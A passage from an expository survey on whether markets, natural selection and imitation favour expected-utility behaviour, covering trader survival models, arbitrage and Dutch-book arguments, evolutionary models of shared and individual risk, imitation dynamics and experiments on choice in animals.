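Attitude to risk matters again if total supply keeps growing. Suppose supply grows by 2.1% a day, Ruth and Sam are equally patient, and their relative risk aversion, which measures how fast u′ falls as consumption rises, is 3 for Ruth and 2 for Sam. Growth lowers Ruth's survival index by about 0.042 and Sam's by about 0.021. The difference is slightly larger than Sam's error of 0.020, so Ruth vanishes. Blume and Easley point out that growth would have this effect even without risk. The effect depends on how willing each trader is to put off consumption in a world that is getting richer.

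Even when traders have identical utility functions, poor forecasters may survive in a growing economy. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) show in *Market Selection* that this requires both total supply and relative risk aversion to be unbounded. If either is bounded, accurate forecasters win. A trader may also keep affecting prices after their share of consumption has shrunk to almost nothing.

When traders' beliefs are unlimited in variety, lucky traders can even drive out skilled ones. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Skilled traders watch the urn and always know the exact odds. Every other trader has a fixed belief about the chance of red, and these beliefs cover every number from 0 to 1. If relative risk aversion is below 1, the skilled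 traders as a group lose everything to those whose fixed belief happens to match the long-run frequency of red. Prices still become accurate.

### Traders who do not maximise expected utility

A few models pit traders who violate the axioms against traders who satisfy them. Most of this work concerns ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described. In one standard account, the trader considers a set of probabilities and chooses the portfolio with the best worst case across that set.

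Scott Condie studied such traders in 2008. According to Blume and Easley's survey, they can survive alongside accurate expected-utility maximisers if the economy as a whole faces no risk. In that case, the traders Condie studied insure themselves completely, so they lose nothing, but they have no effect on prices.

If the total supply is uncertain, someone has to bear the risk. Ambiguity-averse traders who refuse to bear it miss the reward the market pays for it, and the other traders' wealth gradually outgrows theirs. If they accept some risk, they act as if the worst of the probabilities they consider were the true one, just as expected-utility maximisers with wrong beliefs would. Condie found that their share of wealth shrinks towards zero either way, provided that the true probability lies inside the set they consider and not at its edge.

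In *Survival with Ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) doubted that Condie's result showed a general weakness of ambiguity aversion. His expected-utility maximisers knew the true probabilities and his ambiguity-averse traders didn't, so the difference in information might have decided the outcome. The worst-case rule his ambiguity-averse traders followed is also an extreme form of caution. Guerdjikova and Sciubba gave all traders the same correct information and used a milder form of ambiguity aversion. In their main case, the odds change unpredictably every period, so nobody can learn them.

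In some market models, ambiguity-averse traders behave like expected-utility maximisers with slightly wrong beliefs and possibly a different degree of patience. Under aggregate risk, whether they keep their wealth depends on how their ambiguity aversion changes as they become better off.

| Aversion to ambiguity as the trader becomes better off | Effect on saving | Outcome on average |
|---|---|---|
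| Stays the same | No change in effective patience | Vanishes |
| Falls, in constant proportion | Saves more, especially when close to ruin | Survives and affects prices |
| Rises, in some cases | Saves less when close to ruin | Vanishes |

So some traders who violate expected utility theory do survive alongside well-informed traders who satisfy it, and they survive because they save more.

Loss-averse investors feel a drop in the value of their stocks more keenly than an equal rise. In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang put one in a market with an investor who is not loss-averse. If the two are otherwise alike and the parameters are realistic, the loss-averse investor's share of wealth eventually falls towards zero because they are too cautious about stocks. This happens very slowly, and after 100 simulated years they still have, on average, more than half of their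 original share.

Small differences in saving reverse the result. In Easley and Yang's model, each investor has a number for how readily they postpone consumption when interest rates rise. If this number is 0.7 for the loss-averse investor and 0.5 for the rival, the loss-averse investor takes over the market. The same can happen if the loss-averse investor is 2% more patient than the rival.

Easley and Yang give both investors recursive preferences, so the rival in this model isn't a standard expected-utility maximiser either. These preferences combine present consumption with a valuation of the future, and separate dislike of risk from willingness to wait. Such an investor may care about when they learn a gamble's result, even if the timing doesn't change what they consume. Expected utility over streams of consumption doesn't allow that. Easley and Yang also cite Jaroslav Borovička's finding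 that, among traders with recursive preferences, some with distorted beliefs survive under realistic assumptions.

### Arbitrage and the appearance of rationality

These models follow wealth over long periods. Some argue more directly that arbitrageurs, who profit without risk from inconsistent prices, will take money from irrational traders immediately. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, argue that where people can trade for money, avoiding arbitrage amounts to maximising subjective expected utility.

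They call a gamble acceptable to an agent if she is willing to take it at any small scale an opponent chooses. They also assume that the sum of two acceptable gambles is acceptable, because bets this small don't change how she feels about other bets. De Finetti's theorem then implies that an opponent can't combine her acceptable gambles into a sure loss if and only if some probability distribution gives each of them an expected value of at least zero.

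This distribution need not match what she believes. Suppose a share costs $20 and will be worth either $36 or $12 in a year, and the interest rate is 8%. With interest, $20 becomes $21.60, so the price makes sense for someone who values money equally in both cases and gives the good outcome a probability of 0.4. Investors might all believe the true probability is 0.5. If an extra dollar is worth one and a half times as much to them in the bad case, they will still pay only $20. Nau and McCardle call the 0.4 a risk-neutral probability. It is proportional to

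the agent's probability for the outcome × the value to her of an extra dollar if it happens.

An observer who sees only her trades can't separate the two factors.

Nau and McCardle reject completeness, so an agent need not have a single settled price for a bet. One trader may buy a $1 ticket only at 40 cents or less and sell it only at 60 cents or more. If another buys at 55 and sells at 75, an outsider who deals with both can sell at 55 and buy at 60. The gap between the market's buying and selling prices is then 5 cents, compared with 20 for each trader. If a third trader offers 65, the outsider can buy from the first at 60 and sell to the third for a sure profit. So the market, which Wentworth had compared to a committee without a utility function, can come closer to having settled prices than any of its members. Nau and McCardle write that "Bayesians are made, not born", because they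 think individuals come to look rational by adapting to the market.

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It models a competitive economy in which consumers may have any time-separable preferences and any beliefs about their own future behaviour, and proves that no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The absence of Dutch books therefore doesn't distinguish consumers with standard preferences from those with non-standard ones.

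Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a consumer who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. He always gives the present twice as much weight as any later day. Today he wants to eat equal amounts on the two later days, but tomorrow he will want to eat twice as much that day as the next. He doesn't expect this change.

| | If one trader makes all the offers | If traders compete |
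|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader with no competitors can charge the consumer as much as he will pay for each swap, which leaves the consumer with less on every day. Competing traders offer better and better terms until none can profit from the swap, so the consumer can change his mind and trade back at no cost.

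The two results are compatible because their agents trade on different terms. Nau and McCardle's agent lets an opponent choose any combination of the bets she accepts, so her valuations must be consistent at that moment. Laibson and Yariv's consumer trades at market prices, which competition has already made consistent. He always exchanges goods for others of equal market value, so a series of trades can't leave him with less of everything.

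Expected-utility maximisation in Nau and McCardle's sense is also a weak requirement. It covers only small bets at one time, and a trader who meets it may behave quite differently when the stakes are large. The consumer in the example meets a similar requirement each day. He trades until the rate at which he would swap a little of one day's food for another's matches the market price, so his valuations look orderly at any moment. But an observer couldn't tell from them that he will want something different tomorrow.

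This removes much of the pressure that Omohundro expected markets to exert. When many rivals find the same inconsistency in an agent, they compete for its business until no profit is left. Exploitation is easiest for a monopolist, or where trading has costs. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier abstract for the same project, concludes that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only against people who mispredict their own behaviour.

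The protection has limits. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and trades at competitive prices to 3, 2 and 1. His total is still 6 and nobody has exploited him, but judged by his preferences on any of the three days, he would have done better not to trade. Over a longer period, someone who keeps moving consumption forward in this way may well lose wealth relative to patient traders, but so would a consistent but impatient trader. The theorem also assumes that the market reaches an equilibrium. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when preferences change over time, there may be no prices at which markets clear and everyone correctly foresees what they will do.

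Yariv and Laibson also found that, under mild conditions, a standard model with consistent preferences can explain any pattern of demand in a market like theirs. But if the consumers' preferences are inconsistent, that model will poorly predict what they do in other markets.

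## Models of evolution and imitation: whose choices spread

Lineages of organisms grow by multiplication, as a bettor's wealth does, so the Kelly rule applies to them too. But a lineage is spread over many individuals, and its growth depends on whether they have good or bad luck together. A risk is individual (economists say "idiosyncratic") if it falls on each member separately, like the chance of meeting a predator, and shared ("aggregate") if one event determines the outcome for the whole population, like a harsh winter. Most real risks are a mixture, as Okasha (2011) notes in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*.

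Suppose each member of a type leaves either three offspring or one, with equal chance, and then dies. The offspring inherit the type. If every member draws separately and the type is numerous, the average is close to two offspring per member, so the type roughly doubles each generation. If one draw decides for everyone, the type triples in half the generations and stays the same size in the other half. Its typical growth factor per generation is then √(3 × 1), or about 1.73.

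Now add a third type, whose members draw separately for 2.9 offspring or 0.9. (We can read the fractions as averages.)

| Offspring | Who shares the draw | Growth per generation | Descendants of 1,000 founders after ten typical generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 1 | Nobody | 2 | 1,024,000 |
| 3 or 1 | Everyone | 1.73 | 243,000 |
| 2.9 or 0.9 | Nobody | 1.9 | 613,000 |

An individual that cared only about its own offspring would prefer 3 or 1 to 2.9 or 0.9, however the draw is made, because it would have more offspring with either good or bad luck, at the same odds. Yet the third type outgrows the second by almost 10% a generation, and after 100 generations it will typically have about 10,000 times as many descendants per founder. The selection argument assumes that selection removes agents that follow dominated strategies, but here selection favours a strategy that is dominated in terms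 of the individual's own offspring.

### Robson's result

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson 1996), the economist Arthur Robson built a general model of this kind and found that a fixed environment selects for expected-utility behaviour, while a varying one may not.

In a fixed environment all risk is individual, so the type with the highest average number of offspring takes over. Let ψ(x) be the average number of offspring that an animal leaves if it gets an amount of food x. If a type's behaviour gives it x₁ with probability q₁, x₂ with probability q₂ and so on, its growth per generation is

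q₁ψ(x₁) + q₂ψ(x₂) + …

This is the expected utility formula, with ψ as the utility function. Suppose an animal leaves no offspring if it finds nothing, two if it finds one unit of food and three if it finds two units. A sure unit leads to 2 offspring, and an even chance of two units or none leads to 1.5 on average. A type that takes the sure unit will spread, and its members will behave as though they were maximising expected utility and disliked risk.

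This argument for expected utility is more direct than the money-pump argument because it doesn't depend on an exploiter or on any premise about how the animal plans ahead.

In a varying environment, the type that takes over is the one with the highest value of

π₁ ln(m₁) + π₂ ln(m₂) + …

where π₁ is the probability of the first kind of environment and m₁ is the average number of offspring that the type's members leave in it. Individual luck averages out inside each m, before we take the logarithm. Shared luck does not.

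If all the risk is shared, selection still favours maximising expected utility, but with a different utility function, the logarithm of the number of offspring. Sinn (2003) proved in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* that a population with any other preference will almost certainly dwindle to nothing relative to one with this preference. His proof assumes that all members of a population have the same luck in each generation, which Okasha calls a special circumstance.

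When animals face both shared and separate risks, no utility function over their own offspring can describe the choices that selection favours. Any such function gives "3 or 1, with equal chance" the same value whether the animals share one draw or each draw separately, but selection favours the separate draws. In Robson's example, a type that takes a shared gamble on nine offspring or one loses to a type that takes separate gambles on 8.5 or one, because the first multiplies by 3 each generation and the second by 4.75.

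*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) clearly illustrates the violation of independence with an example from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan. Winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. White animals are hidden in snowy winters and dark ones in clear winters. Suppose hidden animals leave four offspring and conspicuous ones die without leaving any. An all-white lineage dies out in the first clear winter, and an all-dark one in the first snowy winter. But if each animal turns white with probability one half, about half the lineage is hidden every winter, so the lineage doubles every year.

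An expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss between two options to both options, because the expected utility of the toss lies between theirs. Selection favours the toss over both options here, even though every animal of all three types has an even chance of four offspring or none.

Theodore Bergstrom's squirrels, which Robson also describes, go further, since some of them accept worse prospects than they could have. A squirrel that gathers enough nuts for a long winter has a 50% chance of surviving the autumn. One that gathers enough for a short winter has a 75% chance, but it starves if the winter is long. If one winter in a hundred is long, the lineage grows fastest when each squirrel prepares for a long winter with 3% probability. The squirrels that do so have a 50% chance of living until spring, instead of the 74% they would have had by preparing for a short winter, but without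 them the lineage would die out in the first long winter.

### Changing the model of time and allowing variety

Robson's result depends on his animals reproducing in separate generations. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, let births and deaths happen continuously. They found that shared changes in birth and death rates then affect selection exactly as individual risk does, so selection still favours expected-utility maximisers. Roughly, this is because growth rates add up over time. A population that grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year half the time and 1% the other half grows at 2% in the long run. So does one whose members are always evenly divided between the two rates.

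Natural disasters are an exception in their model because they reduce the population all at once. Suppose each storm kills either 20% or 80% of a lineage, with equal chance. Over many storms, the lineage's numbers are typically multiplied by √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 per storm. If each member instead had an independent 50% chance of dying, the factor would be 0.5. Selection therefore favours avoiding shared risks more strongly than independent risks with the same average death rate, and no expected-utility formula captures this difference.

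The result for birth and death rates also depends on the rates being the same at every age. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes a 2019 model by Robson and Samuelson in which both rates vary with age. In that model, the difference between the two kinds of risk generally returns, but it doesn't always favour individual risk. Fertility and mortality do vary with age in most animals, so Robson's violation is probably not just a product of his assumption of separate generations, but its direction is less certain than his first model suggested.

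The other successor drops the assumption that everyone in a lineage has the same preferences. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider a choice between one offspring for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 4 offspring or 0.25, where everyone who gambles in a generation gets the same outcome. The population stays the same size if everyone takes the safe option, and also, in the long run, if everyone gambles, because √(4 × 0.25) is 1. But if half of them gamble, the population averages 2.5 offspring in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so in the long run it grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation.

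A population can achieve this split without coin tosses if some members are bolder than others. Heller and Nehama work out the best mix of attitudes to risk for every gamble of this kind. The boldest member values a gamble at its ordinary average, which is 2.125 offspring in the example. The most cautious values it at its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), which is about 0.47. The members in between have preferences that no expected-utility formula can represent.

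However, a much simpler population does almost as well. Heller and Nehama gave each member an ordinary utility function for shared risk, with relative risk aversion spread evenly from 0 to 2. In simulations, this population achieved 99.85% of the best possible growth. If that shortfall recurred every generation, the simpler population's size relative to its rival would fall to about a fifth of its starting value after 1,000 generations. But the optimal preferences are complicated, and they would lose this advantage if carrying them out reduced an animal's offspring by more than 0.15%.

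This result only partly supports expected utility. By assumption, everyone in the model is neutral towards individual risk, so all but the boldest members treat the same odds differently depending on who else shares the outcome. They maximise expected utility when they compare shared gambles, but their choices among gambles in general do not maximise expected utility over their own offspring.

### Offspring relative to everyone else's

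Curry argued in 2001, drawing on work by the biologist Alan Grafen and the mathematician John McNamara, that evolved choices again fit expected utility if we describe the outcomes differently. Evolutionary success depends on a type's share of the population, so an outcome should be an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average.

Suppose all the animals but one take the shared gamble on three offspring or one, and the remaining animal considers drawing separately for 2.9 or 0.9.

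| | Good generation | Bad generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else's offspring | 3 | 1 | |
| Shared gamble, relative to everyone else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate gamble, relative to everyone else | 1.9/3 = 0.63 | 1.9/1 = 1.9 | 1.27 |

The separate gamble now has the higher expected value, because offspring born when others have few make up a larger share of the next generation. An animal that maximised its expected relative number of offspring would therefore make the choice that had looked irrational.

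The animal's best choice also depends on what the others do. If everyone drew separately, the population would average 1.9 offspring in every generation. The shared gamble would then score 2/1.9, or about 1.05, and the animal should switch to it. The two gambles are equally good when about 19% of the population takes the shared one. A lineage that splits in this proportion grows by a factor of about 1.91 per generation, slightly faster than one whose members all draw separately.

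Curry's reply succeeds as mathematics. It resembles the trick of describing outcomes as whole histories, which makes any behaviour consistent, but it is much more constrained. Its description of outcomes comes from the model of selection, is the same for every animal, and has a definite utility function, so it could turn out to be false.

It changes the claim, though, which was that selection produces agents that don't waste the things they want. An animal that satisfies the axioms in Curry's sense will still accept fewer offspring at every level of luck, and someone who watched it choose between gambles over food would see it violate independence. To predict its choices, we would have to know what risks the rest of its species faced and how they responded.

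It is also doubtful that selection could produce such an animal. Okasha points out that to compare its number of offspring with everyone else's, an animal would have to know how many the others have, which is probably impossible for most organisms. Even the number of its own offspring is a poor guide to which option is better. In an example from Robson and Robalino, one option gives two offspring two times in three and one offspring otherwise, while a second option has these odds reversed. An animal that tries each option once and sticks with the more successful, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on the worse option a third of the time. A built-in preference for the better option avoids this mistake. Robson and Robalino use this to explain why animals want food and sex rather than descendants as such.

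Okasha compares the problem to cooperation between relatives. Someone who cares only about their own payoff may find it rational to betray a brother, but evolution has largely removed the conflict by making people care about their kin. Selection could in principle do something similar for risk, by making animals care about how many offspring they have relative to the population average. But that average is harder to recognise than a brother. If selection can only make animals want food and offspring for themselves, Okasha concludes, we should expect them to violate expected utility theory.

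### Distorted probabilities

Selection could also correct an animal's choices by distorting how it weighs probabilities. McNamara showed in 1995 that the fastest-growing type maximises a weighted average of its offspring across environments, where each environment's weight is proportional to its probability divided by the average number of offspring in the population. When everyone takes the shared gamble, the weights are proportional to 0.5/3 and 0.5/1, so the good generation gets a weight of 0.25 and the bad one 0.75. The shared gamble is then worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, and the separate one is worth 1.9. This ranking is the same as Curry's, but the animal now appears to treat the bad generation as more likely than the good one, although the two are equally likely.

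Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, connect this kind of pessimism to rank-dependent utility, one of the main rivals to expected utility theory. In rank-dependent utility, an agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, applies a weighting function w to the probability of doing at least that well. An outcome's weight is the amount w rises when we add that outcome's probability to the total probability of the better ones. A pessimist's w is never above the true probability.

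For example, if w(θ) = θ², a 50% chance of the better of two outcomes gets a weight of 0.25. The same function can produce the Allais choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, of $1 million be 1 and of $5 million be 2.

| | Ordinary expected utility | Pessimistic weights |
|---|---|---|
| L₁: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| L₂: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| L₃: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
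| L₄: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities picks L₂ and L₄. The pessimist picks L₁ and L₄, as many people do.

Price and Jones trace the pessimism to the effect of zeros in a multiplicative process, where no number of good years can make up for one in which a lineage dies out. Their example is herders in northern Kenya, who keep camels as well as goats, although goat herds grow three times as fast. A household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has an almost 70% chance of lasting long term, compared with 0.4% for one that keeps only goats.

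Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the animal's valuation of food reflects only the effects on survival and fertility, and can't also allow for bad years. The probability weights therefore have to make the whole correction for bad years. If the valuation could change too, and all the risk were shared, a logarithmic utility function would be enough without distorting the weights. So the model shows that selection can favour distorted weights in an animal with a particular design, but the Kenyan herders' choices don't show whether people have that design.

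Selection can also favour risk-seeking when agents make random errors, as in simulations by Wu and Pulcu (2026), *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*. In the first set, 15 strategies competed, combining three attitudes to risk with five ways of weighting probabilities, and reproduced in proportion to their winnings. The strategy that simply compared average rewards took over when errors were rare, but a risk-seeking strategy won when they were common. In a second set of 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 randomly generated strategies, the winners tended to be risk-seeking.

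Wu and Pulcu found that the risk-seekers made fewer poor choices because they tracked the difference in value between options more precisely. A likely reason is that their utility function exaggerates large rewards, which widens the gaps between options and makes a random error less likely to reverse a choice. If so, selection favoured this bias because it compensated for random errors, and risk-seeking would lose its advantage in an agent that made none.

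### Choices that go in a circle

Violations of transitivity have a different source. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) proved in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal which gains food as fast as possible can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its choice between two options can also depend on a third. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the model's two premises: the options available now help to predict those available soon, and the options do not all take the same time to handle.

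These premises can lead to a cycle. In a simplified case, a predator meets prey in pairs, can handle one animal at a time, and won't find anything else for a while.

| Prey | Time to catch and eat | Time until it escapes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| B | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| C | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 |

1. Faced with A and B, the predator should take A. After four minutes B is still there, so it gets both. If it took B first, A would escape.
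2. Faced with B and C, it should take B, since C will still be there two minutes later. If it took C first, B would escape.
3. Faced with A and C, it can catch only one, because each escapes while the predator is eating the other. It should take C, which has more energy.

This cycle is much less damaging to expected utility theory than Robson's result. The predator is choosing between amounts of energy rather than between A and B themselves. It chooses between 8 units and 3, then 12 and 9, then 9 and 5, and takes the larger amount every time. The cycle disappears once we describe the outcomes as total energy, which the predator can obtain for itself. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* notes that the violations in McNamara and his colleagues' model occur only when an option may not be available later. Even so, they show that an animal's choices between pairs can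 mislead anyone trying to infer its preferences.

Alasdair Houston, McNamara and two colleagues have used the same idea to explain some human attitudes to gambling. People tend to take risks for unlikely gains but avoid them when a gain is likely, and they do the reverse with losses. The University of Bristol's *evolution and gambling* describes their model, in which these attitudes can arise because an animal's current net income often predicts its conditions in the near future. The same attitudes don't help at a roulette table, where past results don't predict future ones.

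### Copying other people's choices

Behaviour also spreads when people copy one another, which can happen much faster than evolution. Cubitt and Sugden (1998) modelled this in *The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation*. In their model, a large population faces the same decision repeatedly. Each time, agents revise their behaviour as follows.

1. An agent chooses a lottery and sees what it wins.
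2. It compares its winnings with those of another agent picked at random.
3. It switches to the other agent's lottery with a probability that depends only on what the two of them won.

We define ψ(x, y) as the probability that an agent who won y copies one who won x, minus the probability that the agent who won x copies the one who won y. If x is drawn from one lottery and y from another, the average of ψ is the net tendency of agents to switch from the second lottery to the first. When there are only two lotteries, the one that agents switch to on balance takes over the population, so we can call it the "preferred" lottery under imitation.

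Which preferences imitation selects depends on how agents copy each other. If ψ(x, y) equals u(x) − u(y) for some function u, then the net pull is the difference between the lotteries' expected utilities, and imitation selects expected-utility behaviour. This happens, for example, when agents copy those who won more with a probability proportional to the difference in winnings. But the model doesn't require ψ to have this form, and Cubitt and Sugden proved that the preferences imitation selects don't have to satisfy independence or transitivity.

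Suppose agents are equally likely to copy anyone who did better than they did, regardless of how much better. They choose among three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes.

| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | $5 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | $5 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 | $5 |

If we compare random prizes from two of the options, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. So a population that can choose only between A and B will end up with A, one limited to B and C will end up with B, and one limited to A and C will end up with C.

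Choices among the same lotteries also violate independence. A beats B, but if each is mixed with C by a coin toss, the B mixture beats the A mixture. The pull of the A mixture on the B mixture is a quarter of the sum of three pulls: A on B, A on C, and C on B. The first is positive and the other two are negative, and all three are the same size, so the sum is negative.

When all three lotteries are available at once, the population need not settle on anything. Let a, b and c be the shares of agents using each lottery. A gains users from B and loses them to C, and the others follow the same pattern, so for some constant k

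- a changes at the rate k × a × (b − c),
- b changes at the rate k × b × (c − a),
- c changes at the rate k × c × (a − b).

Suppose the shares start at 60%, 30% and 10%. At first, A and C grow at the expense of B. As B's users become scarce, A has few left to win over and loses more and more users to C. C becomes the most popular, then B, then A again. The product of the three shares stays at 0.018, because their growth rates add up to zero. Equal shares would have a product of 0.037, so the population keeps circling the even split without reaching it.

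In *A Comment on "The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation"*, Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth (2002) recognised that this process is identical to the replicator dynamics, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population's average. In this case, the payoff is a lottery's net pull on the rest of the population, and the average is always zero because one lottery's gain is another's loss. With the three lotteries above, the population is in effect playing rock-paper-scissors.

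Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth then used known results about such games to describe what can happen in general. If there is a balanced mix that uses every option, the population circles it indefinitely, sometimes along very complicated paths. If there is no such mix, the population moves away from some options and towards others, and they thought this pattern could tentatively count as preferences produced by evolution. In the circling case, they agreed with Cubitt and Sugden that the outcome can't be meaningfully interpreted as a preference, because the balanced mix counts as both the best option and the worst.

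They also found that agents who copy blindly behave as if they were pursuing a utility. At any moment, we can define a lottery's utility as its net pull on the population, which gives a complete and transitive ranking that fits the expected utility formula. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the utilities of A, B and C are proportional to 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3. But these utilities change as the shares do, and each lottery in turn ranks highest. There is a fixed utility function only if the population settles down. As with Curry's relative offspring, the agents maximise something only if we define it by what everyone else is doing, and here the utilities may change too quickly to predict anything.

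A trader could exploit such a population if people copied one another's decisions one swap at a time. Taking ten cents off each of A's prizes doesn't change how often it beats B, so people would learn to pay ten cents for each swap round the cycle, like the taxi passenger. But if people could see how others fared over a whole circuit, those who had kept A and saved the 30 cents would come out ahead in six comparisons out of nine, so refusing to swap would spread.

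## Experiments with animals and people

An animal may choose consistently because consistent ancestors left more offspring, or because it lost food through inconsistency and learned from it. Only inherited consistency is a product of selection between agents, since learning changes an individual's choices without removing anyone from the population. Experiments on innate behaviour are therefore mostly evidence about selection, while experiments in which people repeatedly lose money are evidence about learning.

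### A ranking in flies and a cycle in worms

*Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which male fruit flies chose between two females. The females came from ten inbred lines. Flies within a line are genetically identical, so the researchers could repeat each pairing with different males. They tested all 45 pairs of lines, then checked whether the majority choices among each set of three lines formed a ranking or a cycle. Of the 120 sets, 95% formed a ranking, compared with about 75% expected from random choices. A repeat of the experiment also gave 95%, and males of an unrelated strain reached 99%. Males that couldn't see, or couldn't detect certain chemicals on the females' bodies, ranked the lines in much the same way.

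Each male chose only once, so the experiment couldn't test whether any one male's choices were consistent. The ranking describes the population, though the agreement between the two strains suggests that most males share it. The males were virgins, so they couldn't have learned the ranking from earlier matings, which makes the result relevant to selection.

The evidence that the ranking helps the males is weaker. Their choices correlated with the number of offspring each line produced, but only when Arbuthnott and colleagues left out one of the ten lines, whose females were unpopular but highly productive. Some females were also readier to mate than others, which influenced the outcome. When the researchers corrected for this, the males' remaining preferences were still mostly transitive but did not correlate with the number of offspring.

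Nematode worms can have circular preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different attractive chemical on each side, and counted how many went each way. They compared 28 options, nearly all different doses of seven chemicals. In more than 85% of cases, the worms preferred whichever option attracted them more strongly on its own.

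At certain doses, however, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group of worms with different but individually consistent rankings could have produced this cycle, as a company board can by majority vote. To test this, the researchers took the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl and gave them the same choice again. This time most of them went to the diacetyl, so they weren't a minority with a different ranking.

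The cycle arises because the smells interfere with one another unequally. A moderate background of diacetyl made the worms avoid trimethylthiazole, but a background of trimethylthiazole didn't make diacetyl any less attractive. Recordings from the worms' sensory neurons suggest that the interference begins there.

Worms follow these smells by instinct, so selection has left the cycle in place. But Iwanir and colleagues had adjusted the doses to find a strong cycle. Only 3% of the 243 sets of three different chemicals that they could confidently classify were full cycles. They also didn't measure whether the cycle reduces the amount of food a worm finds. If worms rarely meet these smells in these combinations, selection has had little opportunity to remove the cycle.

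### Inconsistent, or just hungry?

An experimenter can easily mistake a change in an animal's circumstances for inconsistent preferences. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) offered starlings a large meal after a long delay or a small meal after a short one. They also trained the birds with a decoy, an option worse than both. Adding a decoy can change which of the other two options people prefer, which shouldn't happen if they have a fixed ranking.

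One decoy was slow but large, and the other was quick but small. Both gave half as much food per second of delay as the main options. But the birds had to wait a minute between feeding opportunities anyway, so over a whole session they ate more with the large decoy than with the small one.

Six starlings received no other food during the experiment. They seemed to favour the large meal more when they had trained with the small decoy. Some comparisons between the two kinds of training also failed a standard test of rationality, that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. Another six birds received extra food to make up the difference in intake, and they showed neither effect. The researchers then removed the decoys and varied only the amount of extra food, which was enough to shift the birds' preferences between the two meals.

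So the birds were apparently responding to how much they had eaten. A large, delayed meal is worth more to a hungry bird than to a well-fed one, and the apparent inconsistency came from treating the two meals as the same outcome. The groups were small, and six birds are too few to rule out a weak effect of the decoys themselves. But hunger explains why the effect appeared in one group and not the other.

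Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could also explain some earlier findings. In one experiment, grey jays chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where the danger presumably seemed greater. Jays from one training group were more willing to go further in, which looked like an effect of the options they had seen before. But they had collected only about 25 raisins during training, compared with 62 for the others, so they had more to gain from the risk. Hummingbirds that appeared to change their ranking of two flowers when a poorer one was available may also have been getting less energy, because they made some of their visits to the poorer flower.

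Unlike the trick of describing outcomes as whole histories, adding hunger to the description of an outcome led to a prediction that could have failed. The prediction was that feeding the birds would change their choices even with no decoy. Without such a test, an observer may be unable to tell an incoherent animal from one whose options the observer has described wrongly. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals.

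The same problem arises even when one option contains everything in the other and more. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, offered twelve capuchins either a piece of a favourite food or the same piece with a less popular food added. As a group, the monkeys preferred both. But when they liked the extra item much less and the next trial came 10 seconds later, eight of the twelve showed no clear preference. With 30 seconds between trials, the number fell to five. The monkeys would usually eat the unpopular food when it was offered alone, so turning it down looks like a dominated choice, but it may not be one if eating it delays the next chance of something better.

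### A costly preference that grows with experience

An animal can also lose food without making inconsistent choices. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave six starlings two options, each with a ten-second wait before food arrived or didn't. One option delivered food half the time, and the birds had to wait to find out. The other delivered food only 20% of the time, but a signal showed immediately whether it would come. The birds could not act on this information.

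The birds came to choose the informative option 99.9% of the time, and so missed 60% of the food they could have had. When the researchers reduced that option's chance of giving food to 10%, the birds still chose it and missed 80% of the food. Their preference weakened only when the chance was 5%, and it reversed when the option never gave food.

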